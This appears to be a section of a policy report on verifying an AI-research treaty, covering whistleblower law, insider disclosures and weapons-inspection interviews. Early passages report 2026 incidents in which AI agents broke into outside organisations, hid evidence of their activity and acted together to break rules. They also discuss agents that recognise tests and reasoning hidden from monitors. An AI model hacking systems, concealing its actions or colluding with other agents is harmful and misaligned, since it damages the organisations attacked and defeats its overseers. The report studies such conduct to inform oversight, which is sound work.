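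Having many potential witnesses offers less protection when they are AI agents than when they are people. Ten thousand copies of one model have the same training, so if one copy ignores a violation, the others probably will too in the same circumstances. In the simple model, they therefore count as closer to one witness than to ten thousand. Agents can also work together to break rules, as those in the Hugging Face attack did.

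Inspectors could test whether the reporting behaviour was still there by slipping staged violations into an agent's ordinary work and seeing whether a report arrived, much as Portnoy's test letters would have tested the post. The company must not know which tasks are staged. The agent must not be able to tell either, which is difficult because models can sometimes recognise a test. The inspectors would also have to compare a hash of the tested model with a hash of the model on the machines that do the research. Even if every staged violation led to a report, the company might be running another model at a site the inspectors had never visited.

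An agent's report would be most useful when it contained something people could check. If the agent reported a training run with no recorded approver, inspectors could ask the engineers on duty at the time who had authorised it. They would not need to decide whether the agent was trustworthy, and following up might add only one question to their next routine visit.

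## Disclosures by AI company staff and the laws that protect them

AI company staff have issued many public warnings since 2024, but a Verifier could have used very few of them, because it would need something it could check, such as a date, a document or the name of the cluster used for a training run. Insiders have mostly published opinions about where the industry is heading and facts about how companies treat their critics. The law does little to encourage more specific disclosures. In the United States and the European Union, it protects certain reports to an employee's own authorities but makes no provision for reports to a treaty body.

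### What insiders have made public

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that he risked losing nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned, and that OpenAI backed down when the press covered the story. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, told a Senate hearing that people who signed also had to keep the agreement secret, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A Verifier could use this disclosure by asking to see the contracts. They would reveal nothing about the research, but they would show that silence from former staff is weak evidence of compliance.

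In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In it, they gave their opinion that AI could cause human extinction. They also complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, when the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The complaint about whistleblower laws applies equally to research automation, which no law limits.

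Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had more effect on politicians. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still worked there, publicly agreed with his accusations. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* describes members of both parties calling for regulation within days. The statements that caused this reaction were judgements about risk and did not identify an experiment or decision that an inspector could investigate.

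Two OpenAI employees came closer to producing usable evidence, although they wrote to their executives rather than the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that they sent warnings months before OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations. The employees were worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests, according to their e-mails as reported in Business Standard's article of the same title (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule. An inspector could ask for these e-mails and question the people who received them. The e-mails are also relevant to automation, because a company that does not monitor its agents cannot know what those agents decide on their own.

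In September 2026, an article described the design of OpenAI's Astra model. The design reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning steps less visible to people. This matters to a Verifier because an agent's written reasoning may show whether it chose an experiment itself or followed an instruction. OpenAI suspected a leak, but nobody has publicly identified the source.

None of these disclosures measures how much research AI was doing or describes a project that ran without people. Coxon said he did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, responded to his resignation by writing that it was "hard to overstate" the danger of speeding towards recursive self-improvement. The detailed figures, such as OpenAI's ratio of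 agent workdays to human ones, are self-reported. An employee could help a Verifier most by confirming or contradicting a published figure, which the best-known disclosures have not done so far.

### How the agent incidents came to light

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into computer systems outside the companies that ran them. Insiders had good opportunities to reveal these incidents, but the first public account usually came from someone else, which suggests that insiders don't often reveal secrets.

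| Incident | Who made it public |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI then admitted that its agents were responsible |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents take over a German-language wiki | Independent researchers |
| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents target the Australian government for a second time | OpenAI |

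Anthropic disclosed its three breaches on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency. The Associated Press credits OpenAI with the disclosure about US government sites, and the security company Asymmetric Security later added that the agents had hidden evidence of their activity there. OpenAI knew about the wiki for some time before outsiders did. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, says it reportedly knew for months, while Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks. Many employees could presumably have come forward in either period. Some may have spoken to reporters anonymously, but no named employee was the first to reveal any incident in the table.

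Outsiders discovered the Hugging Face and wiki incidents because the agents left traces on other people's computers. A laboratory that hands its research over to agents leaves no such traces, so there would be no victim to report it and no public website for researchers to examine. The Verifier would have to rely much more on insiders, who contributed least to the discovery of these incidents.

### The dismissals of October 2026

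OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* traces the dismissals to the article about Astra's design. While looking for the article's source, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The company suspected them of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

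The three deny breaking any rules. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the non-profit organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had given him only one reason, the way he communicated with METR, and had put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to Koch and his co-authors, Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's e-mail, which she could see because of an IT error, and had reported it within minutes.

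On 9 October, OpenAI denied that it had fired three safety researchers for raising safety concerns and cited a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

The case is a warning for treaty drafters because Korbak's contact with METR was part of his job. Every laboratory under inspection would need an employee to answer technical questions, and the employer could later claim that this person had disclosed too much. The list of permitted topics that Baker and colleagues propose would protect the employee as well as the company's secrets, if the employer had approved it in writing.

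Existing law would probably not protect such a person. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), whom Nolan quotes, says that California protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their own company, but not those who inform private organisations or the press. He doubts that the law should protect disclosures to outside safety groups. A company could hardly keep a secret if any employee could lawfully share it with any group with "safety" in its name. The case for protecting reports to a treaty body is much stronger, but Californian law doesn't name one.

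### California's SB 53

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco discovers that a model has been starting large training runs that no person approved. Suppose also that the United States has joined a treaty that forbids this, but Congress has not passed a law to implement it. Although the US Constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties are not enforceable as domestic law until Congress legislates. If this treaty is one of them, the training runs violate the treaty but no American law.

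California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so a laboratory could far exceed the treaty limit without being covered by the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found only two publicly known developers above the threshold in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI.

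All employees of these companies may report violations of the law. Only "covered employees" may also report dangers that don't involve a violation, and the Act defines them as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI points out that this definition could cover only a few members of a safety team or almost anyone who works on information security, and expects that a court may have to decide. Contractors do not qualify, although companies often hire them to test models.

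A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
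- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The engineer would probably not meet this test. An unapproved training run might eventually produce a model that escapes and kills people, but she would need reasonable grounds to connect this run with more than 50 casualties. If she maintains training software and has no responsibility for safety, she may not be a covered employee at all.

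Critics blame late amendments for the law's narrow scope. San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts protected all employees, contractors and board members, but that changes made between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed protection for most of these people. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, arguing that broader protection would let more people misuse it to expose trade secrets. The law does protect covered employees who report a danger before it causes harm, contrary to the article's claim that it gives no protection until harm occurs. Most of the Act's definitions of a "critical safety incident" require actual harm, but that term helps determine who is a covered employee, not what that employee may report.

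SB 53 could still protect the engineer through the company's own safety framework. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, and must comply with it or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promised that a named person would approve every large training run, an unapproved run would break California law, and any employee, covered or not, could report it. A treaty could require companies to include this promise. Otherwise, a company could remove it at will and would only need to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

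The same developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are the closest thing in American law to a regular declaration of what AI does inside a laboratory, but developers need not disclose how much of the research AI does, and the public has no right to see the summaries. Because the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, an employee who knew that a summary contained one could report it as a violation.

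### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report incidents. The state relies on its general labour law to protect informants. That law covers anyone, including contractors, who reasonably believes that an employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The conduct need not be illegal or endanger 50 people.

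Our engineer would therefore have a better chance in New York than in California. She would still have to explain how an unapproved training run endangered the public, and it would be hard to show that the danger was "specific" when the harm depends on what a future model might do. Under the labour law, employees must also generally try to alert their employer before they go to a public body. There are exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent or the employee reasonably fears that the employer would destroy evidence. She would need one of these exceptions to avoid alerting a manager who was responsible for the run.

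In 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert encouraging AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq. The summary lists the laws she could enforce, which cover safety disclosures, data security and hacking. Her office would probably read a report about automating AI research, but she might have no power to act on it.

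The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to infringements of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and shareholders, as well as their relatives and colleagues who might suffer reprisals at work. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025.

The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its preamble mentions models that train other models as a possible source of such risks. An engineer in Paris could therefore report her employer for ignoring this risk, but not for automating research, which the Act does not limit. Her report might fail if the company had never released the system, because the Act mainly concerns models that companies place on the European market.

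### The federal bill

The bill most likely to protect such a report is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced with bipartisan support. It would let current and former employees and contractors report an "AI violation". The term means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

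The reference to national security would help the engineer. She could argue that breaking a treaty on automation might provoke a rival to attack, a response that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a rival to consider. This argument doesn't depend on whether the training run itself is dangerous, and she would not need to predict the number of casualties. A court might still consider the threat of attack too speculative.

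Under the bill, a whistleblower who faced retaliation could get her job back, with double back pay and compensation. No contract could waive these rights. But she would have to complain to the Labor Department first and might wait 180 days before she could sue. AIWI wants Congress to add injunctions, which a court could grant once there was reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. SB 53 already allows them. Speed matters to a Verifier because a dismissed engineer can no longer see what the laboratory is doing.

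The bill has not become law. Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical provisions in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in that month's midterm elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any bill that the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished will lapse in January and have to be reintroduced.

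Congress might also weaken the protections that already exist. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House package that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Anthropic has privately circulated a draft bill that would protect whistleblowers but override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Most Californian employees may report only violations of law, so if Congress cancelled a company's duty to follow its own framework and did not replace it with a similar one, they could no longer report a broken promise about approving training runs.

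### Reports that stay at home

The table shows whom an employee may inform under each law.

| Law | Recipients |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or covered colleagues who can investigate |
| New York's labour law | Supervisors, and legislatures, courts and agencies in the United States |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | The employer, national authorities and EU bodies; the public in limited cases |
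| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | The US Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues who can act |

None of these laws names a treaty body or a foreign government. The federal bill refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without specifying an American one, so a lawyer could argue that an international inspectorate qualifies. A court would probably reject that argument, since every other recipient the bill lists is either American or inside the company.

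Domestic protection may be enough if a company breaks the treaty without its government's knowledge. The government would have reason to want a report, and it could investigate, stop the training runs and tell the other side what it found. If the government ordered or knowingly approved the violation, a report to the Attorney General would only reveal who had noticed. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so an engineer on a secret government project would have particular difficulty claiming its protection.

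A rival government would see almost nothing of these reports. California may share covered employees' reports with the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but it exempts the reports from its public records law. From 2027, its Attorney General must publish an annual summary that combines the reports and removes identifying details. A Chinese analyst might learn from this summary that employees were worried, but not which laboratory their concerns were about.

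The European rules allow an indirect way around this, because an informant may go public and keep her protection if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. A foreign Verifier could then read her account in the press. AIWI recommends a similar rule for the federal bill. But publicity would warn the laboratory and might expose trade secrets to every competitor, so a confidential report to inspectors would usually be better.

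### The legal risks of reporting abroad

An American engineer who went directly to a treaty body could break several laws, depending on what she disclosed and who received it. Her risk would be lowest if she said only that no person had approved a training run on a certain date. Saying so would probably breach her confidentiality agreement, and her employer could dismiss her and sue. But that fact is less likely to be a trade secret, which must have economic value because competitors do not know it. Her risk would increase if she described the model's design to explain why the run mattered, and increase again if she handed over code or logs.

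The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official to report a suspected violation of law. It does not cover disclosures to an international inspector, and a breach of a treaty that Congress had not implemented might not count as a violation of law. California's general whistleblower law allows employers to act against staff who reveal trade secrets.

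Helping a foreign government makes the offence more serious. Under the Economic Espionage Act, anyone who passes on a stolen trade secret, knowing it will benefit a foreign government, faces up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. This could apply to the engineer even if she reported to an international agency that her own country belonged to, because MIRI's draft treaty would have the agency pass every report, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If she read that clause before sending any technical details, a prosecutor could argue that she knew China would benefit.

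Export controls cover technical information as well as goods. If an engineer shows controlled technology to a foreign inspector in San Francisco, American law treats this as an export. A deliberate violation carries up to 20 years in prison. The rules apply to information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The name of the person who approved a run would almost certainly be safe to disclose, but details of chip designs might not be. The federal whistleblower bill would not protect an engineer who broke these rules, because it covers only a "lawful act" by the informant.

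The Espionage Act of 1917 carries the heaviest penalties. It punishes people who give national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it, even if the information is not classified. The usual maximum sentence is ten years in prison for each offence. If the recipient is a foreign government and the informant has reason to believe that the information will help that government, the maximum is life imprisonment or, in a few circumstances, death. Courts have generally held that the Act does not cover information that the government makes no effort to keep secret, which would include much of what happens in a commercial laboratory today. An engineer on a classified military project would be at much greater legal risk. The Act has no defence for people who acted in the public interest.

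If an informant reported to a rival state regularly or for money, the relationship itself could also be a crime. An American law requires most people who agree to act under a foreign government's direction to notify the Attorney General, and failing to do so carries up to ten years in prison. A government that offered rewards and asylum, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, would therefore be inviting the informant to take risks from which it could protect her only after she had escaped.

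A recent arrest has given companies more reason to be suspicious of foreign contacts. On 13 October 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that, according to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. Secretly recording executives is very different from reporting a treaty violation, but a security team that sees only an engineer's messages to a foreign official may not be able to tell which she is doing.

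The same security problems also affect how many people could act as witnesses. According to NDTV, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. This made spying easier, but it also meant that an engineer could notice a training run outside her own team. In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security. If those engineers restrict access to the code, the company will be better protected against foreign governments, but fewer employees will be able to tell an inspector what other teams are doing.

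The routine visits that Baker and colleagues propose would require hundreds of engineers to speak to foreign inspectors every month. Congress would first have to make those conversations lawful. It could make breaching the treaty a federal offence, so that existing laws on reporting violations applied, and name the treaty body as a permitted recipient of reports. It would also have to exempt disclosures within the agreed limits from trade-secret, export-control and espionage law. Without these changes, a lawyer would probably advise even a willing engineer to say nothing.

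## What inspectors' interviews have revealed

Inspectors with the right to question staff do not have to wait for someone to come forward. United Nations inspectors had that right in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, on better terms than an AI treaty is likely to offer, but most of the scientists they asked to interview in private refused.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear programme, and a new UN Special Commission dealt with the rest.

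The Commission's questions about biological weapons worked best when it already had a record that Iraqi officials had to explain. By 1995, its inspectors had learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for culturing bacteria. The officials said it was for hospitals, which could have used only a small fraction of that amount. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. It did not admit that it had put them into weapons until August, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected.

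The inspectors left Iraq in 1998. When they returned in November 2002, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, had replaced the Special Commission. Resolution 1441, which the Security Council passed that month, allowed UNMOVIC and the IAEA to question anyone in private, at a place the inspectors chose. The inspectors could also take witnesses and their families abroad, and they alone could decide whether an Iraqi official attended an interview.

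By 27 January 2003, UNMOVIC had asked 11 people for interviews. All of them would speak only with an Iraqi official present or at the government's own monitoring directorate, according to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003). Inspectors called such officials minders. If the 11 had decided freely, they would probably not all have set the same conditions. The government may have told them what to say, or they may all have been afraid of the same police.

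On 20 January, Iraq promised to encourage people to accept private interviews, but the promise changed little at first. A press statement from the IAEA (2003) and UNMOVIC reports that UNMOVIC had approached three people both before and after the promise and still had no private interview by the end of the month.

The timing of scientists' agreements to private interviews suggests that the Iraqi government decided when they could talk. The first came just before Blix held talks in Baghdad on 8 and 9 February. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council*, reported that three people who had previously refused had agreed, but that nobody had done so since. When he addressed the Council again on 7 March, Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, said that 10 of 38 people had accepted, seven of them in the past week. According to the Congressional Research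 Service's *Iraq*, the government had reportedly discouraged private interviews until about mid-February.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, UNMOVIC held 14 of the 54 private interviews it requested. It also carried out 731 site inspections. Iraq almost always let inspectors into sites promptly and without advance notice, but they had much more trouble getting people to talk.

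Some scientists came without a minder but insisted on taping the conversation. In March, the IAEA reported that an interview had failed because a chemical researcher demanded a tape. Since 28 February, five interviews, including this one, had failed over a condition set by the interviewee, while nine had gone ahead. A scientist could use a tape to prove to the security services that he had said nothing disloyal, but the services could also demand to hear it. Blix thought interviews with no third party and no tape would be the most credible.

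Even then, he doubted that anyone in Iraq could speak free of pressure, and on 7 March he said he would soon request interviews abroad. UNMOVIC left Iraq less than two weeks later, before any took place. Interviews abroad might not have removed the pressure, since a scientist could have taken his wife and children with him but probably not his parents, brothers and cousins.

### What Iraqi scientists could and could not show

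The private interviews were often long. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews* describes one with a senior scientist that lasted about four hours, and two with a missile expert and a chemical engineer that lasted about two and a half hours each. Blix said UNMOVIC's first three private interviews were informative, and that interviews were useful despite their shortcomings.

Iraq said it had destroyed chemical and biological weapons in 1991 with no inspectors present. Blix's experts doubted that anyone could still measure what workers had poured into the ground years before, so UNMOVIC needed documents or the workers' testimony. On 12 February, Iraq named 83 people who had taken part in destroying the chemical weapons. Blix reasoned that if Iraq had such detailed records of who took part, it must also have records of how much they destroyed.

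Interviews also helped the IAEA investigate the high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The United States suspected they were for enriching uranium. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, told the Security Council on 7 March that it had found no evidence that Iraq wanted them for anything but rockets. The agency had design documents, purchase records and minutes of meetings, and its interviews with Iraqi staff helped explain why the engineers had kept changing the specifications. Interviews would be similarly useful to inspectors of AI laboratories, because logs can show that a laboratory changed direction without showing who wanted the change or why.

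A scientist who had poured away a tank of nerve agent could describe doing so, but he couldn't prove that nobody had kept another. One Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. In February, Blix asked Iraq to hand over any such weapons or provide credible evidence that they did not exist. After the invasion, he repeated that nobody should conclude that something exists merely because it is unaccounted for, as UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reports.

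In 2004, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. The scientists who refused to speak alone in January 2003 therefore had no such stockpile to hide. Their refusals were weak evidence of a violation because frightened people would have refused whether or not there was one. An AI treaty that defined a refusal as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, should distinguish between a government that forbids an interview and an employee who declines one.

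Employees also cannot prove that no agent has ever started a large training run by itself. If a rule required a named approver for every large run, inspectors could at least pick a run from the log and question the approver about it.

### South Africa and Iran

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993. Blix, who directed the IAEA at the time, later told the Security Council that South Africa had won the world's confidence by cooperating wholeheartedly with inspectors for two years.

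South Africa had destroyed the bomb designs before it admitted the programme, so the IAEA relied heavily on old production records from the enrichment plant. Inspectors calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant should have produced and compared the result with what the government declared. Staff who had worked in the programme could explain the records without fear, because their government wanted the inspectors to believe them. The case shows that an honest government can benefit from letting its staff talk, especially when it has lost or destroyed some documents, but it doesn't show that interviews can expose a government that is lying.

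The IAEA tried for years to question Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom it regarded as the central figure in Iran's past work on nuclear weapons, but Iran never allowed it. In December 2015, the agency reported without his testimony that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. It based this conclusion on documents, intelligence from member states and its own inquiries. Fakhrizadeh was killed in an attack near Tehran in November 2020.

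Iran's refusal protected secrets, but Iran also had a real security concern. Between 2010 and 2012, attackers killed four Iranian nuclear scientists, and Iranian officials accused the IAEA of leaking names. An AI treaty could create the same danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage a rival's project, and a saboteur who obtained a list of the researchers inspectors most want to question would learn whose loss would hurt the project most.

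### Interviews under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has permanent rules for interviews. Scher cites its Verification Annex as a precedent because it explicitly lets inspectors interview facility staff. The annex also requires representatives of the inspected state to be present, so minders like those Blix tried to exclude have a right to attend.

The annex sets out how to settle a dispute over a question:

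1. Inspectors may ask only for information they need for the inspection.
2. The state's representative may object that a question is irrelevant.
3. If the head of the inspection team insists that it is relevant, the team puts the question to the state in writing.
4. The team may record any refusal to allow an interview or an answer, with the state's explanation, in the part of its report on cooperation.

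These rules suit an inspector who wants a plant engineer to explain what a pipe is for, but they would be much less useful for persuading her to reveal a crime her government had ordered. Disputed questions also go to the state instead of the employee, and the state can draft the reply with its lawyers. For AI, the procedure could still work for questions about trade secrets, provided the company could not use it to block questions about who had approved a run.

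### How questioning can expose a lie

People are poor at recognising liars by their manner, and interviewers do better when they look for contradictions. In a 2006 review of experiments with more than 24,000 participants, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

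One way to detect a coordinated lie is to question people separately about something they did not expect to discuss. In a 2009 experiment, Aldert Vrij and colleagues interviewed pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together at a restaurant, some of whom were lying. The liars had prepared for the obvious questions, but their answers matched less well than those of truthful pairs when they were asked where things were in the room or told to draw it. By comparing these answers, especially the drawings, the researchers could classify up to 80 per cent of participants correctly.

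Another way is to hold back evidence. In a study published in 2006, Maria Hartwig and colleagues trained police trainees to let a suspect give a full account before revealing the evidence. The trained interviewers judged about 85 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 56 per cent for untrained ones. For an AI inspector, the evidence could be the company's declaration or its computing logs. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA routinely compares what states report with what inspectors collect and with other sources, such as news reports and scientific papers. An interview would add another account to compare.

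Both experiments used students or trainees who had invented a story for the occasion. Laboratory staff could prepare for months, with their government's help, so inspectors should expect lower success rates.

Choosing interviewees at random stops the state from sending only its best liars. If 30 of a laboratory's 300 researchers know about a violation, inspectors who draw 20 names have an 89 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 30. If only five people know, the chance falls to 29 per cent. Automation would tend to leave only a few people who know, and inspectors would then do better to question everyone. They would be certain to interview all five, but would still have to recognise that those five were lying.

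### Lie detectors

Inspectors might want to use a polygraph, which measures breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating while someone answers questions. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff. He also cites the US National Research Council's 2003 finding that scientists had not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

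The Council gave the example of polygraph tests on 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. Even if the tests were more accurate than most studies support, examiners who set them to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. If the examiners reduced the false alarms to about 40, they would miss eight of the 10 spies.

If three of 300 researchers in a laboratory were hiding a violation, the test at its first setting would flag about 50 people, of whom two or three would be guilty. Scher argues that even weak signals could prompt further investigation, and so would sponsor research into better methods. A flag would raise the chance that a researcher was guilty from 1 to about 5 per cent, but the test would also put nearly 50 innocent researchers under suspicion in a system that relies on their goodwill.

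Baker and colleagues acknowledge that better lie detection could make interviews more reliable, but they decline to recommend developing it because of its potential for abuse, and they leave it out of their research priorities. Their caution seems justified for human-source verification. A government with a reliable lie detector could ask every engineer who met with inspectors whether she had reported anything, and so identify the informants the treaty needs.

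### Proposals for interviewing AI researchers

Wasil and colleagues propose that an international team visit AI developers, review their code and records, and interview important staff. The interviews would be semi-structured, meaning that inspectors prepare some questions but may follow up on the answers. Inspectors would ask about security concerns, and the interviews would help them assess whether the company takes safety seriously. Wasil and colleagues say a developer could evade such inspections by hiding code or by moving the work to an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer. Asking interviewees at the registered company where former colleagues had gone could help inspectors detect such a move.

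Under Article IX of MIRI's draft treaty, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, verification "could include" interviewing people who used to work on research the treaty restricts or who now work in related fields, monitoring their employment and whereabouts, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments would have to help carry out whichever measures the treaty's inspectorate adopts, but the article doesn't specify whether interviews would be private or whether researchers could refuse them. It is far vaguer on these points than Resolution 1441.

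The number of people to interview could be manageable. The notes to the article quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, as saying in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. One pair of inspectors holding two interviews a day could question 150 people in 15 weeks. But with enough automation, a secret project could manage with people outside this group.

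Scher proposes interviewing officials as well as researchers. He suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the inspectors. A foreign inspector might try to recruit a researcher or extract secrets, but an official who could hear the answers would be a minder. As a compromise, the official could watch through a window without hearing the conversation. The official could then see a bribe or a threatening gesture but would not hear a question about trade secrets, so the researcher would have to report that herself.

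Scher also proposes that companies register their research plans in advance and that at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. Inspectors could ask about both the plans and the statements. Scher admits that a capable violator could easily get false signatures, but inspectors could make lying harder by questioning each signatory separately about what they had checked before signing.

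### A sample interview about automation

Suppose a company declares that people choose every experiment on a project with 40 researchers. On the morning of a visit, inspectors draw eight names and question all eight at once in separate rooms, so that nobody can warn the next person. They already have a log of each experiment's number, start time and approver, but not its content. They might ask the following questions.

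| Question | What to compare the answer with | How easy it is to rehearse |
|---|---|---|
| Does a person choose every experiment? | The declaration | Very easy |
| Who chose the last ten experiments you worked on? | The log; colleagues' answers | Easy for names, harder for reasons |
| Which experiment did the team reject, and who argued against it? | Colleagues' answers; meeting notes | Hard if inspectors pick the week |
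| Who read the results first, and what did they change afterwards? | Records of who opened the files; the next experiment's start time | Moderately hard |
| When did you last overrule an agent? | Records of edits and cancelled runs | Easy to invent, hard to match to the records |
| What stopped when the agents were last offline? | Outage records; computing use that day | Hard if inspectors choose the outage |
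| Who decides when the usual approver is on holiday? | Leave records; approvals on those dates | Moderately hard |

Inspectors would often learn more from follow-up questions. If an engineer says she chose experiment 212, the inspector can ask what she expected to happen, what surprised her and what she would have tried instead. Someone who designed the experiment can usually answer at least some of this, while someone who only approved an agent's list may know little beyond the title.

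A poor answer from one person would prove little, because busy researchers forget things. Inspectors would need to know how well honest researchers remember their work, which each government could learn by holding practice interviews at its own laboratories. If researchers there could explain seven of their last ten experiments on average, and the eight interviewed at the inspected company could explain only two, the inspectors would have good reason to look further.

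The question about the outage is useful because the answer describes something that happened, whereas the answer to "How much do you rely on agents?" is an opinion. If coding stopped but people kept discussing results and planning the next experiments, they were probably still directing the research. If nobody could say what the project would have tried next, the agents may have been making those decisions. A complete halt would not show that they were, because researchers who make every decision themselves may still be unable to run anything without agents.

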